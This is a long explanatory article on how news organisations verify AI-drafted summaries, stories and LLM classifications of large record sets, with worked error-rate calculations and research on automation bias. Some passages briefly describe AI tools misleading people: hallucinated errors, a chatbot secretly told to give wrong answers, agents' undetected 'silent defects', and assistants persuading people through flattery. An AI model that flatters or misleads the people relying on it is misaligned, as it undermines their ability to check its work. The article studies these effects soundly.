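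However, Johanna Johansson, who works in the AI Foundations unit at the same company, Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She was describing AI-generated content in general, whereas the Bergens Tidende editor was describing summaries of stories that reporters had just finished. Trattner suggests that such a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that a checker who knows the story may spot the remaining ones faster, but Trattner can't separate the two effects.

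The second effect is easy to see in the reading time. A reporter who has just finished a 700-word story can read a 150-word summary of it in under a minute and will probably notice a wrong name immediately. A colleague who hasn't seen the story must read it first, which takes about three minutes at 250 words a minute, or about as long as the reporter would have needed to write the summary. If the text is a draft based on a three-hour meeting, a checker who wasn't there may have to go through much of the recording. Most of the time spent on a check therefore goes to learning what the text should say, which the story's author already knows.

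Surveys of office workers loosely fit this explanation. Trattner cites a Workday survey of 3,200 employees in which rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. In another survey, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, people spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't, and often someone else had produced it. However, the documents were longer than a news summary, and respondents estimated their own time.

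Bloomberg's summaries had a worse start than those at Bergens Tidende, though it's impossible to say whether their error rate was higher without knowing how many Bloomberg published. The Washington Times (2025) found that Bloomberg had removed AI summaries from at least 20 published stories within about three months of the tool's launch. Bloomberg said that its subject experts evaluated the summaries to keep improving the model, which is different from approving each one before publication.

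The Sacramento Bee case shows that reporters who know a story can still miss errors in an AI version of it. Under McClatchy's policy, the reporters behind the original Swalwell story had reviewed the AI version, and they missed the confused sentence. CJR suggests that the extra work may be to blame, since McClatchy's writers now have to find errors they would never have made themselves. Reporters may also read too quickly because they know what the sentence ought to say. Checking the AI version takes the original reporters less effort than it would take anyone else, but they still have to compare it with their notes.

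### Drafts from notes and summaries of the news

Bergens Tidende's reporters compare an AI summary with a finished story. At the Cleveland Plain Dealer and its website, Cleveland.com, AI drafts the story from a reporter's notes. The editor, Chris Quinn, announced the job of "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and filled it in January 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* describes the procedure. The reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to the specialist, who prompts the AI tool to produce a full draft. The specialist reviews the draft, then the reporter reviews it a final time before publication.

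The two reviews can catch different errors. The specialist can compare the draft with the notes but usually has no other knowledge of the events. Suppose the notes contain the line "Mayor: no new levy before spring". A draft could have the mayor opposing the levy or planning it for spring. Both versions would fit the notes, and only the reporter would know which is right. But the specialist may notice a missing explanation that the reporter would skip over, because the reporter can fill the gap from memory of the interview.

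This is a bigger check than the one in Bergen, because a 600-word article contains many more claims than a short summary and draws on rough notes that no editor has checked. Reporters on the desk's suburban beats are also expected to file four stories a day, which in an eight-hour day leaves two hours per story for the reporting, the notes and the final review. A reporter who is running late can't easily skip the reporting, so the review is most likely to be cut short.

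The paper's staff disagree about how well the checks work. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR in February 2026 that errors came up sometimes but none had reached publication. She also said reporters were filing as many stories as before and had gained an extra day a week for reporting. *AI Didn't Write This*, from the newsletter Convulsions, quotes a column in which Quinn wrote, "We fact-check everything. Editors review it." But one of several current and former staff who spoke anonymously to The Spokesman-Review said the paper published AI-generated stories with minimal guardrails. Quinn rejected this and said that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft.

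In September 2026, Cleveland.com published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who was on her honeymoon. Durbin said she had neither written nor reviewed any of it. The site replaced her byline with that of its Express Desk, which uses AI tools, and noted that the original byline was an error. It did not apologise for anything in the text. Bylines also need checking, because readers and editors take them to mean that the named reporter stands behind the story.

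*The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes how journalists at the American news site used AI for a smaller task, 150-word summaries of news stories called "cheats". An error got through even though the site's *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* requires journalists to take part at every step, to fact-check any AI-assisted work rigorously before publication, and to have training before they do so.

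A 150-word text is quick to check only if the checker knows the story behind it. When a site summarises another outlet's reporting, nobody in its newsroom has the reporter's notes, so the editor can compare the summary only with the published article. Even a careful comparison will not stop an error in the article from passing into the summary.

The *AI Policy* of Newser, a site that summarises the news, describes an experiment in which AI writes whole stories and an editor checks each one for errors and hallucinations but doesn't rewrite it to improve the style. Newser wants to see what the AI can produce and to refine the prompts. Leaving the style alone may also help accuracy, since an editor polishing sentences has less attention left for the facts. The disadvantage is that readers get clumsier copy.

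### Adding a software checker

Some newsrooms have a program check the AI's work before any person sees it. VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted Media, uses a model to suggest a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, and a journalist then checks those that pass. In some of the newsrooms that use the system, an editor checks them too. Across all those newsrooms, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts in October 2026, according to Trattner.

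Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* describes an experiment with routine news at the Belgian publisher Mediahuis. One AI agent writes a story, and others check it for legal and factual problems. A person then reviews the finished story and publishes it.

VG's rejection rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rejections were justified. Suppose 33 of 200 suggestions are faulty. A perfect checker would reject those 33, or about one in six. If only 20 were faulty, a checker who caught 12 of them and rejected 21 sound ones would have the same rejection rate, but most of the rejections would be mistakes and 8 faulty suggestions would remain. Someone would have to examine a sample of both the rejected and the accepted suggestions to tell these cases apart.

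The reason for having several checks is that each one can remove errors the previous one left. Suppose a tool produces 20 faulty outputs in a week. Software catches 60% of them, or 12, and leaves 8. A journalist then catches 70% of those 8, which is 5.6 on average, and 2.4 get through:

20 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.7) = 2.4

The journalist working alone would have let 6 through. The software also uses few resources, so it makes sense to run it first and leave less for the person to find.

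This benefit depends on the journalist checking as carefully as before. Someone who knows that a program has already checked the text may trust the program too much, which is a form of automation bias. If the journalist caught only 25% of the remaining 8 errors instead of 70%, 6 would get through, and adding the software would not have improved accuracy.

### When both checkers miss the same errors

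The calculation also assumes that the errors the software missed are no harder for the journalist to catch than the ones it caught. This is often wrong, because both the software and the journalist catch a misspelt name more easily than a missing qualification.

Suppose half of the 20 errors are easy and half are hard. The software still catches 60% of them, and the journalist checking all 20 alone would still catch 70%.

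| | 10 easy errors | 10 hard errors | All 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software catches | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Journalist catches | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Errors that both miss | 0.05 | 3.85 | 3.9 |

The software leaves 1 easy error and 7 hard ones. The journalist misses 5% of the easy errors and 55% of the hard ones, so 0.05 + 3.85 = 3.9 errors get through. That is over 60% more than the 2.4 in the simple calculation, although neither checker has become worse overall. In the worst case, the 6 errors that the journalist would miss when working alone are all among the 8 that the software misses, so all 6 get through.

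A newsroom can reduce the overlap by telling the journalist what the software is bad at. If the journalist then spends less time on the easy errors and catches 75% of them and 65% of the hard ones, the overall catch rate is still 70%, but only 2.7 errors get through.

There is some evidence from science about how much software checkers overlap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. Some errors were false or altered statements, and others were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Litvak began using deletions after a first set of errors proved too easy for the models. A separate model judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked some of those judgements by hand.

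The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, which shows that different systems notice different errors. Running the same model three times didn't turn up additional errors, so a newsroom that wants a second software opinion should probably get it from a different model.

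The pooled result also shows that the systems tended to miss the same errors. Litvak lists results for 11 systems, some of them the same model with different settings. All 11 missed the same 7 errors out of 100. If their misses had been independent, multiplying their miss rates would give an expected 0.015 errors missed by every system.

Those seven errors were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about its absence, but no system did. Litvak connects this with an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying what was missing from a shortened document even though they also had the original.

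A newsroom's checking program would also have the source material, but a summary is meant to omit most of it, so the program would have to judge which omissions matter. A news editor may judge that better than a model. If the same weakness appears in news, the journalist who checks the text after the software should spend more time on missing facts and less on spelling and figures. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, so newer ones may catch more. Psychology papers also differ from news stories, and nobody knows whether the planted errors resemble those real authors make.

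The test didn't measure false positives either. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Most of the other comments weren't about the planted errors. Some may have pointed to genuine flaws in the original papers and others may have been wrong, but Litvak had no experts assess them. At two minutes per comment, an editor would need about 17 hours to review all 512.

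## Checking automated analysis of documents and data

An editor with enough time can compare a whole draft with its source, but nobody has time to check every record when an LLM has sorted tens of thousands of them. People check some of the results, and the newsroom has to work out how far it can trust the rest.

### How a model sorts records

*Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy*, an August 2026 article on the website of the American association Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), compares automated analysis to filling in a spreadsheet. Each row holds one record, such as a police report. Software sends each record to the language model with a question and stores the answer in a new column. The answer can be a category, such as whether the report describes a pursuit (classification), or a fact, such as the date of the incident (extraction).

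A keyword search for "pursuit" would miss a report in which officers "followed the van at high speed for two miles". An LLM would probably recognise the chase, but it might also flag a report in which an officer ran after a loose dog.

Reading everything is rarely possible. At ten seconds each, 65,918 social media posts would take one person 183 hours to read, or about 23 working days. Jordaan reports in *Divining data* (2025) that New York Times reporters had more than 500 hours of leaked video from an election interference group, containing 5 million spoken words. Andrews (2026), in *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, describes a collection of about 2.8 million pages of Californian police records. At one minute a page, reading them all would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work.

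### Leads and counts

A newsroom must decide how carefully to measure the model's errors based on what it wants from the results. Dungee (2026) found, in the briefing *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, that researchers had paid little attention to how newsrooms evaluate AI tools, and warned that no single set of measures suits every use.

Some newsrooms use a model to find leads. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, for example, used machine learning to search over 100,000 documents from regulators and pick out about 6,000 that probably concerned sexual misconduct by doctors, according to CNTI. In this kind of work, a person confirms each item before publication, so a false lead mostly wastes a reporter's time.

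A tool can be useful even when many of its leads are false. Between February and mid-June 2026, more than 100 New York Times journalists put about 4,500 questions to the newspaper's Epstein Files Engine, an AI agent that searches about 3 million pages of government files on Jeffrey Epstein. Many of the leads failed when reporters checked them, but the tool contributed to at least 20 published stories, according to *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Those figures come from the Times's own staff.

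Other stories depend on a count. For an investigation of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, the Times ran two image-recognition models on 525,000 images and concluded that at least 41% of the posts likely contained sexualised imagery of women, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. A reporter can check any one image by looking at it. But the 41% depends on hundreds of thousands of model outputs, so the newsroom has to measure how often they are wrong and whether the errors make the figure too high or too low.

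### Validating a count

Validation starts with a written definition. The question "Is this post about race?" leaves open whether a complaint about diversity hiring counts, so two journalists could answer it differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends a codebook with rules and examples, which later becomes the basis of the prompt. If people who use the codebook still disagree often, a model can't be expected to do much better.

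Next, journalists label a random sample by hand. IRE recommends a few hundred records, or at least several dozen. palewi.re's *Evaluation*, a chapter of a guide to LLM classification for journalists, uses 250. The sample must be random for the result to apply to the whole collection. Andrews instead chose pages likely to contain the wanted document. This is a sensible way to gather examples of something rare, but Andrews warns that the resulting figures don't describe the whole collection.

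It is also safer for reviewers to label the records before seeing the model's answers. Andrews's reviewers saw the first model's label and its reason, then pressed a key to accept or reject them. This was quick, but seeing the model's answer first may have biased their verdicts towards it.

The journalists then compare their labels with the model's and read the cases where they differ. Fang and colleagues asked a model to score the specificity of students' study goals from 0 to 2. The model gave a higher score than the expert in seven of ten test conversations and never gave a lower one. Its explanation for one score showed that it was also giving credit for goals that were measurable and actionable, which the prompt hadn't ruled out. The researchers revised the prompt until agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

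When a journalist and the model disagree, the journalist may also be the one who is wrong. IRE's view is that the journalists are right, which is reasonable as a rule about who decides. But a reporter labelling hundreds of posts will get tired and mislabel some, so each disputed label is worth rechecking before changing the prompt.

After the revisions, the newsroom needs to test on cases that weren't used to make them. Suppose a reporter tries ten prompts on the same 100 records. Each prompt is really 90% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. The best of the ten will typically score about 94% or 95% by luck, and the reporter will choose that prompt and publish a figure that is too high. Fang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the labelled records, using 10–20% to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose between them and 20–30% for one final test.

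Splitting the labelled posts between adjusting the prompt and testing it makes the final accuracy estimate less precise. A reporter with 400 labelled posts might keep only 120 for the final test, and at 93% accuracy the margin of error would be about 4.6 points. IRE's article tells journalists to adjust the prompt until the accuracy is good, but doesn't tell them to test the final version on fresh cases.

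The last step is to publish the method. An IRE article lists five items that a methodology should state and illustrates them with the Washington Post's analysis of Elon Musk's posts on X, which the article's writer carried out. An evaluation set is the sample of cases that people have judged and use to score the model.

| What to state | What the Post stated |
|---|---|
| The underlying dataset | 65,918 posts from January 2023 to mid-April 2026, including 5,146 retweets and 31,663 replies |
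| The model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| The definition | Posts about race or racism, about white people as a group, or about Europe or majority-white countries losing their character |
| The size of the evaluation set | 400 posts |
| The accuracy on that set, and the accuracy of the published numbers if manual corrections changed it | 93%; no separate figure |

### The Musk posts

The Post's main finding was that 6% of Musk's posts over seven months, about 850, were about race, nearly triple the rate for the previous two years. The full story and its methodology note appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk’s online posts show him increasingly focused on race and whiteness* (2026).

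An accuracy of 93% on 400 posts means that the model agreed with the journalist on 372 and disagreed on 28. A different random sample would have given a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 points either way, so the true accuracy is probably between 90.5% and 95.5%. If 7% of the model's answers on all 65,918 posts were wrong, that would be about 4,600 errors. The margin puts the number anywhere from about 3,000 to 6,300.

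These errors matter because posts about race are rare. The 850 flagged posts were 6% of roughly 14,000, while a 7% error rate means almost 1,000 errors, more than the number of posts flagged. If every error were a missed post, the true share would be about 13%. If every flagged post were wrong and the remaining errors were missed posts, it would be about 1%. The accuracy rate alone can't narrow this range, though neither extreme is plausible, and more than half of the flagged posts contained the word "white".

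The figures for the earlier period look odd given a 7% error rate. If 6% was nearly triple the earlier rate, the model had flagged only a little over 2% of those posts. Even if all of those flags were false, they would account for only about 2 of the 7 percentage points. The other 5 would have to be posts about race that the model missed, more than twice as many as it flagged.

More likely, the 400 test posts included more posts about race, or more borderline ones, than Musk's feed as a whole. The model's error rate on the whole feed would then be lower than 7%, and 4,600 would be too high. The Post didn't explain in its note how it chose the 400, and that isn't among IRE's five items, although the article itself recommends a random subset.

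The rise is more certain than the 6% figure. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 1% of all posts in both periods. Without those posts, the shares would be roughly 5% and 1%, a fivefold increase instead of a threefold one, so constant false alarms make a rise look smaller. The finding would be doubtful only if the model's errors had changed over time, for instance because Musk had begun posting more about immigration and the model mistook this for posting about race. Testing the model separately on each period would show whether that had happened.

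### Why accuracy alone misleads

A high accuracy rate can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 5% qualify, and a model classifies 93% of both kinds of post correctly. It would flag 465 posts that qualify and 665 that don't, so more than half of the flagged posts would be errors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that qualify | 465 | 35 | 500 |
| Posts that don't | 665 | 8,835 | 9,500 |
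| All posts | 1,130 | 8,870 | 10,000 |

The model flags 11.3% of the posts, more than double the true share, and only 465 of the 1,130 flags (41%) are correct. There are 19 times as many posts that don't qualify as posts that do, so even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

A program that answered "no" to every post would be 95% accurate here but would miss every relevant post. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a real example from a set of scored summaries, where always giving the most common score would have been 89% accurate. The same problem appears in palewi.re's worked exercise, where a model sorted business names with 93% accuracy overall, but only two of the eight businesses it labelled as bars were bars.

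As a category gets rarer, a larger share of the model's flags are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 belongs to the category and the model wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its flags are false.

Journalists therefore need two error rates instead of one. The false positive rate is the share of non-qualifying items that the model wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of qualifying items that it misses. If both are known, a simple formula recovers the true share:

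true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

In the invented case, this gives (0.113 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07 − 0.07) = 0.043 / 0.86 = 0.05, the correct 5%. The numerator removes the false alarms, and the denominator adjusts for the real cases the model missed. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the same formula under the name "adjusted count".

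The formula's accuracy depends on the error rates put into it. A random test set of 400 posts would include about 380 that don't qualify, which gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points on the 7% false positive rate. The formula gives a true share of 7.8% if that rate is 4.4%, and 2.0% if it is 9.6%. The false negative rate is even less certain, because it is estimated from only about 20 qualifying posts.

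In this case the journalist would do better to ignore the model and use only the hand-labelled sample. Twenty of its 400 posts qualify, or 5%, plus or minus about 2.1 points, which is a narrower range than the corrected count gives. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that a small human sample is unbiased but imprecise, and that adding the model's labels without a correction can introduce bias. The model helps when its false positive rate is very low. If that rate were 0.5% instead of 7%, the same 400 labels would put the true share between about 4% and 6%.

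Better models and statistical methods reduce the need for hand-labelling but don't eliminate it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used three inexpensive recent models to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines. Its method needed 616 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best existing method. Both methods need more labels than an ordinary sample would because they let people stop labelling at any time.

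A tool can also produce a correct total while getting many individual items wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the same share as human labellers. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but these errors happened to cancel out in the total. A newsroom that published the total would have been right by accident, but it could easily have been wrong if it had quoted a flagged tweet without reading it or compared two groups of users.

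### How three organisations arrange the review

ProPublica avoided the problem of error rates by not publishing a count. In early 2025 it used an LLM to analyse about 3,400 National Science Foundation grants that Senator Ted Cruz had listed as promoting diversity programmes or "neo-Marxist" propaganda. ProPublica told the model to suggest why each grant was on the list, and to leave the answer blank if the reason was unclear. It also asked for a short passage from the grant's description that supported the explanation, according to Willison in *How ProPublica Uses AI Responsibly in Its Investigations*.

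A reporter can check each answer quickly by searching for that passage in the original, but the passage doesn't prove that the explanation is right. A $470,000 grant to study the evolution of mint plants contained the words "diversify" and "female", and the reporters concluded that it was probably on the list because of them. Only Cruz's office could have confirmed this, and it didn't respond.

ProPublica says its staff confirmed every detail before publication and called all the people and agencies it named. This was enough for a story built on examples. If the reporters had written that a third of the grants had nothing to do with diversity, they would also have needed a hand-labelled random sample. For an earlier investigation of mental health professionals in Utah, ProPublica and The Salt Lake Tribune used AI to identify disciplinary cases that involved sexual misconduct, and two reporters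 checked each result against licensing records.

The New York Times has built checking into Cheatsheet, a spreadsheet-like tool that any of its reporters can use. It offers "recipes", tested workflows for tasks such as extracting quotations, translating or classifying. A reporter can chain them, for instance to extract the text from social media posts about protests in Turkey and then translate it. Columns filled by AI carry a label warning that someone must verify them, as Nguyen explains in *Inside The New York Times’s A.I. toolkit* (2025). The tool also links results to the original material, so a reporter who wants to use a line from a video can go straight to the recording.

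Times reporters learn to treat these outputs as leads and to check every quotation or finding against the primary evidence. For a story on Donald Trump's age, they used Cheatsheet to score more than six million words of speeches for themes such as rambling and profanity, then chose and vetted a small set of examples. Vetting helps ensure the quotations are accurate, but it can't show whether the scores were equally reliable for older and newer speeches, which a claim about change over ten years would depend on.

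California's Police Records Access Project has a harder job because the public searches its results directly. Journalists requested records of misconduct and serious uses of force from nearly 700 agencies, and the project published about 1.5 million pages in August 2025. It uses LLMs to help organise documents into cases, extract the date of each incident and classify cases by type.

To check these results, project staff read a sample of cases from every year and every type of agency, recorded the correct dates and types by hand, and compared them with the models' answers. Sampling this way can show that a model works well on city police reports but badly on prison records, which a single overall figure might hide. Staff also review by hand every case that the software flags as misconduct.

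That second check is possible because the misconduct category is small. The project has identified a little over 2,000 misconduct cases, compared with about 12,000 use-of-force cases, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Police Records Access Project*. A false positive would also do the most harm in this category, because it would wrongly label a named officer's case as misconduct.

The sample check is the only check on dates, and some dates are wrong or at least confusing. Bellingcat's *Police Records Access Project*, a guide to the database, mentions a record dated October 2023 whose source document describes an incident in September 2014. The project tells users to consult the original files before drawing conclusions. Its public methodology doesn't give the size of the hand-labelled sample or the error rates, so a journalist who wanted to publish a count from the database would have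 to measure the error rates again.

### What checking only flagged cases misses

People who read every flagged case remove the false positives, but they don't find the cases the model missed. In the invented example, reviewers who read all 1,130 flagged posts would confirm 465 and miss the 35 that the model didn't flag. The confirmed total is therefore a minimum, and a careful story would say "at least 465".

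The California project deliberately accepted this risk. Tarak Shah, its data scientist, explains in HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) that the team put precision before recall because the consequences of incorrect outputs were so serious. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of all real cases that the model finds.

Some tools let the user choose between missing fewer documents and getting fewer false matches. Andrews built a small program for the same collection of police records that scores each page on how likely it is to be the start of a notice telling an officer about an investigation. At a cut-off of 0.63, it found 81% of the notices in a human-checked test set, and 88% of the pages it flagged were correct. At 0.42, it found 95% of the notices, but only 69% of the flagged pages were correct. Andrews suggests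 a lower cut-off when a person will review the results, because a reviewer can dismiss a wrong page in a second but will never see a page the program missed.

A program that looks very reliable can still miss many notices. None of the test pages that scored below 0.1 was a notice, and Andrews suggests that a pipeline could reject such pages automatically. But the test set had only 462 pages, and about 2.6 million pages in the collection score below 0.1. If one in 1,000 of those were a notice, the test would probably not have revealed it, and the pipeline would discard 2,600 notices. By comparison, only about 1,600 pages in the collection score above 0.9.

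*AI for Research* tested a model on recordings of New York police encounters. The court-appointed monitor's team had been reviewing random recordings for stops that officers hadn't documented, and 18.7% of those recordings contained one. Of the 300 recordings that the model ranked as most suspicious, 36.3% contained an undocumented stop. Those 300 included half of all the undocumented stops the team had found, and reviewing them would have taken a quarter of the work. The ranking is an excellent way to find examples, but anyone who used it to count the stops would have missed the other half.

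The cases a model misses are also unlikely to be random. A model trained on one county's forms may overlook another county's, which would make the second county's police appear better behaved. Andrews limited the number of training pages from each county for this reason.

The remedy is to read some of the records that the model didn't flag. In the invented example, a reporter could read a random 400 of the 8,870 unflagged posts. Since the model missed 35 posts, the sample would contain one or two of them on average, with about a 20% chance of containing none. If it contained none, the reporter could still be 95% confident that the model had missed fewer than about 70 posts in total, and the story could give a range of roughly 465 to 530 instead of only a minimum.

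An outside list can reveal missing cases that a newsroom would not find by sampling its own records. The California team compares its cases with the incidents that agencies report to the state justice department, and staff follow up when an incident has no matching case. Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records* reports that the team identified thousands of additional cases this way. The comparison works only for incidents that agencies reported to the state.

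## Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss some errors because they never see the records that contain them, but they also miss errors in texts they have read in full. They may trust the tool too much, or the text may read so well that they don't notice what is missing. They may be tired or in a hurry, or may have seen so few errors that they have stopped expecting any. The cause matters because shorter shifts might help a tired editor but not one who trusts the tool too much. Most of the evidence comes from students, online workers and radiologists, so it applies to working journalists only indirectly.

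### Trusting the machine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's work less carefully than a person's. People overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they act on the system's wrong advice. Both are known from settings such as aviation. In a newsroom, an editor might miss a wrong date because a checking program passed the text, or might accept a false "correction" from the program. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so findings from aviation may not apply to newsrooms.

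*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-week study in which five student journalists turned web articles into short TikTok videos using ReelFramer, an AI tool built on GPT-4. The tool suggested characters and wrote a script, which the students edited, performed and filmed. An editor, who was a faculty member on the research team, reviewed the videos every week. The students refilmed the whole video if it had a major problem, or part of it if the problem was minor. Two professional TV journalists later used the same tool for four weeks.

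| | Major problems attributed to AI | Minor problems attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five students, 26 videos | 11 of 15 | 15 of 19 |
| Two professionals, 6 videos | 4 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

The journalists had accepted all these AI faults before filming, even though they had read the scripts closely enough to speak the lines on camera. One line was "a little bird told me", a poor way to attribute information in a news report. When the editor asked the students why they had kept such phrases, they typically said the phrases had seemed OK. One professional filmed a line about "training my own railings". The editor wondered if this was a local expression, but the journalist had assumed the phrase existed because the AI had used it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists deferred to the tool because making this kind of video was new to them.

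The counts are limited evidence of how the tool affected the scripts. The students used it for 20 of their 26 videos (77%), and the editor attributed 26 of the 34 problems to AI (76%). These shares are about the same, so the counts don't suggest that the tool made scripts worse. One student made three videos without it, and all three contained too little information to publish. The editor also decided which problems were the AI's fault after talking to the students, and attributed incorrect information in an AI draft to AI even when a student had edited the script.

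Most of the problems concerned tone or clarity. The most common major problem was a script so cheerful that it sounded like an advertisement. Only 4 of the 26 problems attributed to AI were missing or unclear facts, and the lists include no plainly false statement. Students who leave tone problems in a script might still notice a factual error, such as a wrong name.

The students said they edited about half of each script, but Wang and colleagues also didn't count the faults fixed before filming, so readers can't tell whether the students missed most of the tool's faults or only a few. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model would probably write fewer awkward phrases. Still, the line about railings is hard to explain except by the students' trust in the tool.

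Some of the journalists improved with practice. Every student's first video needed a full reshoot, but two of the five students later made videos that needed no changes. Both professionals did the same by their third attempt. Another student still had to reshoot a whole video on the fifth attempt. All of them had an editor who told them what was wrong, which may have mattered more than the practice.

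In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people went along with an accurate AI assistant more often than an inaccurate one only when they were told the correct answers. The participants, who were not journalists, answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong, and could then change their answers. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

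Newsroom reviewers often work without feedback. If a newsroom publishes a wrong summary and nobody complains, the editor who approved it has no reason to trust the tool less.

People also differ in how readily they trust AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. Among workers who had answered an earlier survey about AI, those with more favourable views of it missed more errors. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, perhaps because they were all already trying hard.

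### Cognitive surrender

In their working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from giving a tool a limited task, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people recruited through a university laboratory and online. The participants were not selected for being journalists.

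Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which secretly followed instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

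In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved correctly in the first and third experiments. The last two columns also include puzzles where participants could have consulted the chatbot but didn't.

| | No chatbot available | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
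|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, with reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, the last two columns differ by 0.81 on Cohen's h, a scale for comparing two proportions on which 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. Across all three studies, people's odds of answering correctly were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. In the first study, access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

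The 79.8% figure makes the harm look larger than it was. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and people with a faulty chatbot available got about 69% wrong. The wrong advice therefore added about 14 percentage points of error, and many of the people who followed it would probably have been wrong without it.

In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. But people without a chatbot also did much better under these conditions. Compared with having no chatbot, using a faulty one lowered accuracy by 19 points with the reward and feedback, and by 12 points without them. This comparison is rough because the no-chatbot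 figures come from a single puzzle per person. Shaw and Nave also introduced the reward and feedback together, so it's unclear which of the two helped.

Solving a puzzle with a chatbot is more like a reporter asking an AI tool a question than an editor checking a draft against its source. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, sees something similar in the newsroom. He told the Reuters Institute that many young journalists there weren't thinking much and wanted to use the tool to finish quickly. This is one editor's impression, and editors complained about young reporters long before AI existed.

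### Text that reads well

Even a sceptical reviewer can miss an error that looks like everything around it. Beck and colleagues planted different kinds of errors in figures that online workers checked with the source table on the same screen. The workers caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules of the task, such as the rule that a figure had to cover the whole company.

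A news summary can contain the same kind of error, such as giving a company's profit for one country as its total profit. The number appears in the source and the sentence reads normally, so an editor who only checks that the number is there will miss the error.

Fluent argument can make a wrong answer more convincing. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI assistant persuaded people much more than a bare statement of which answer was correct. But the conversations also used tactics other than fluent prose, and flattery was the one most associated with success. Reviewers don't usually argue with a draft, so the effect may be smaller for them.

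Reviewers may also not realise they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a "silent defect", a fault with no obvious sign. Participants were often highly confident after missing one, and seeing the outcome of an earlier round didn't correct this. If journalists behave similarly, an editor's confidence in a text is weak evidence that it is sound.

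### Fatigue, rare errors and haste

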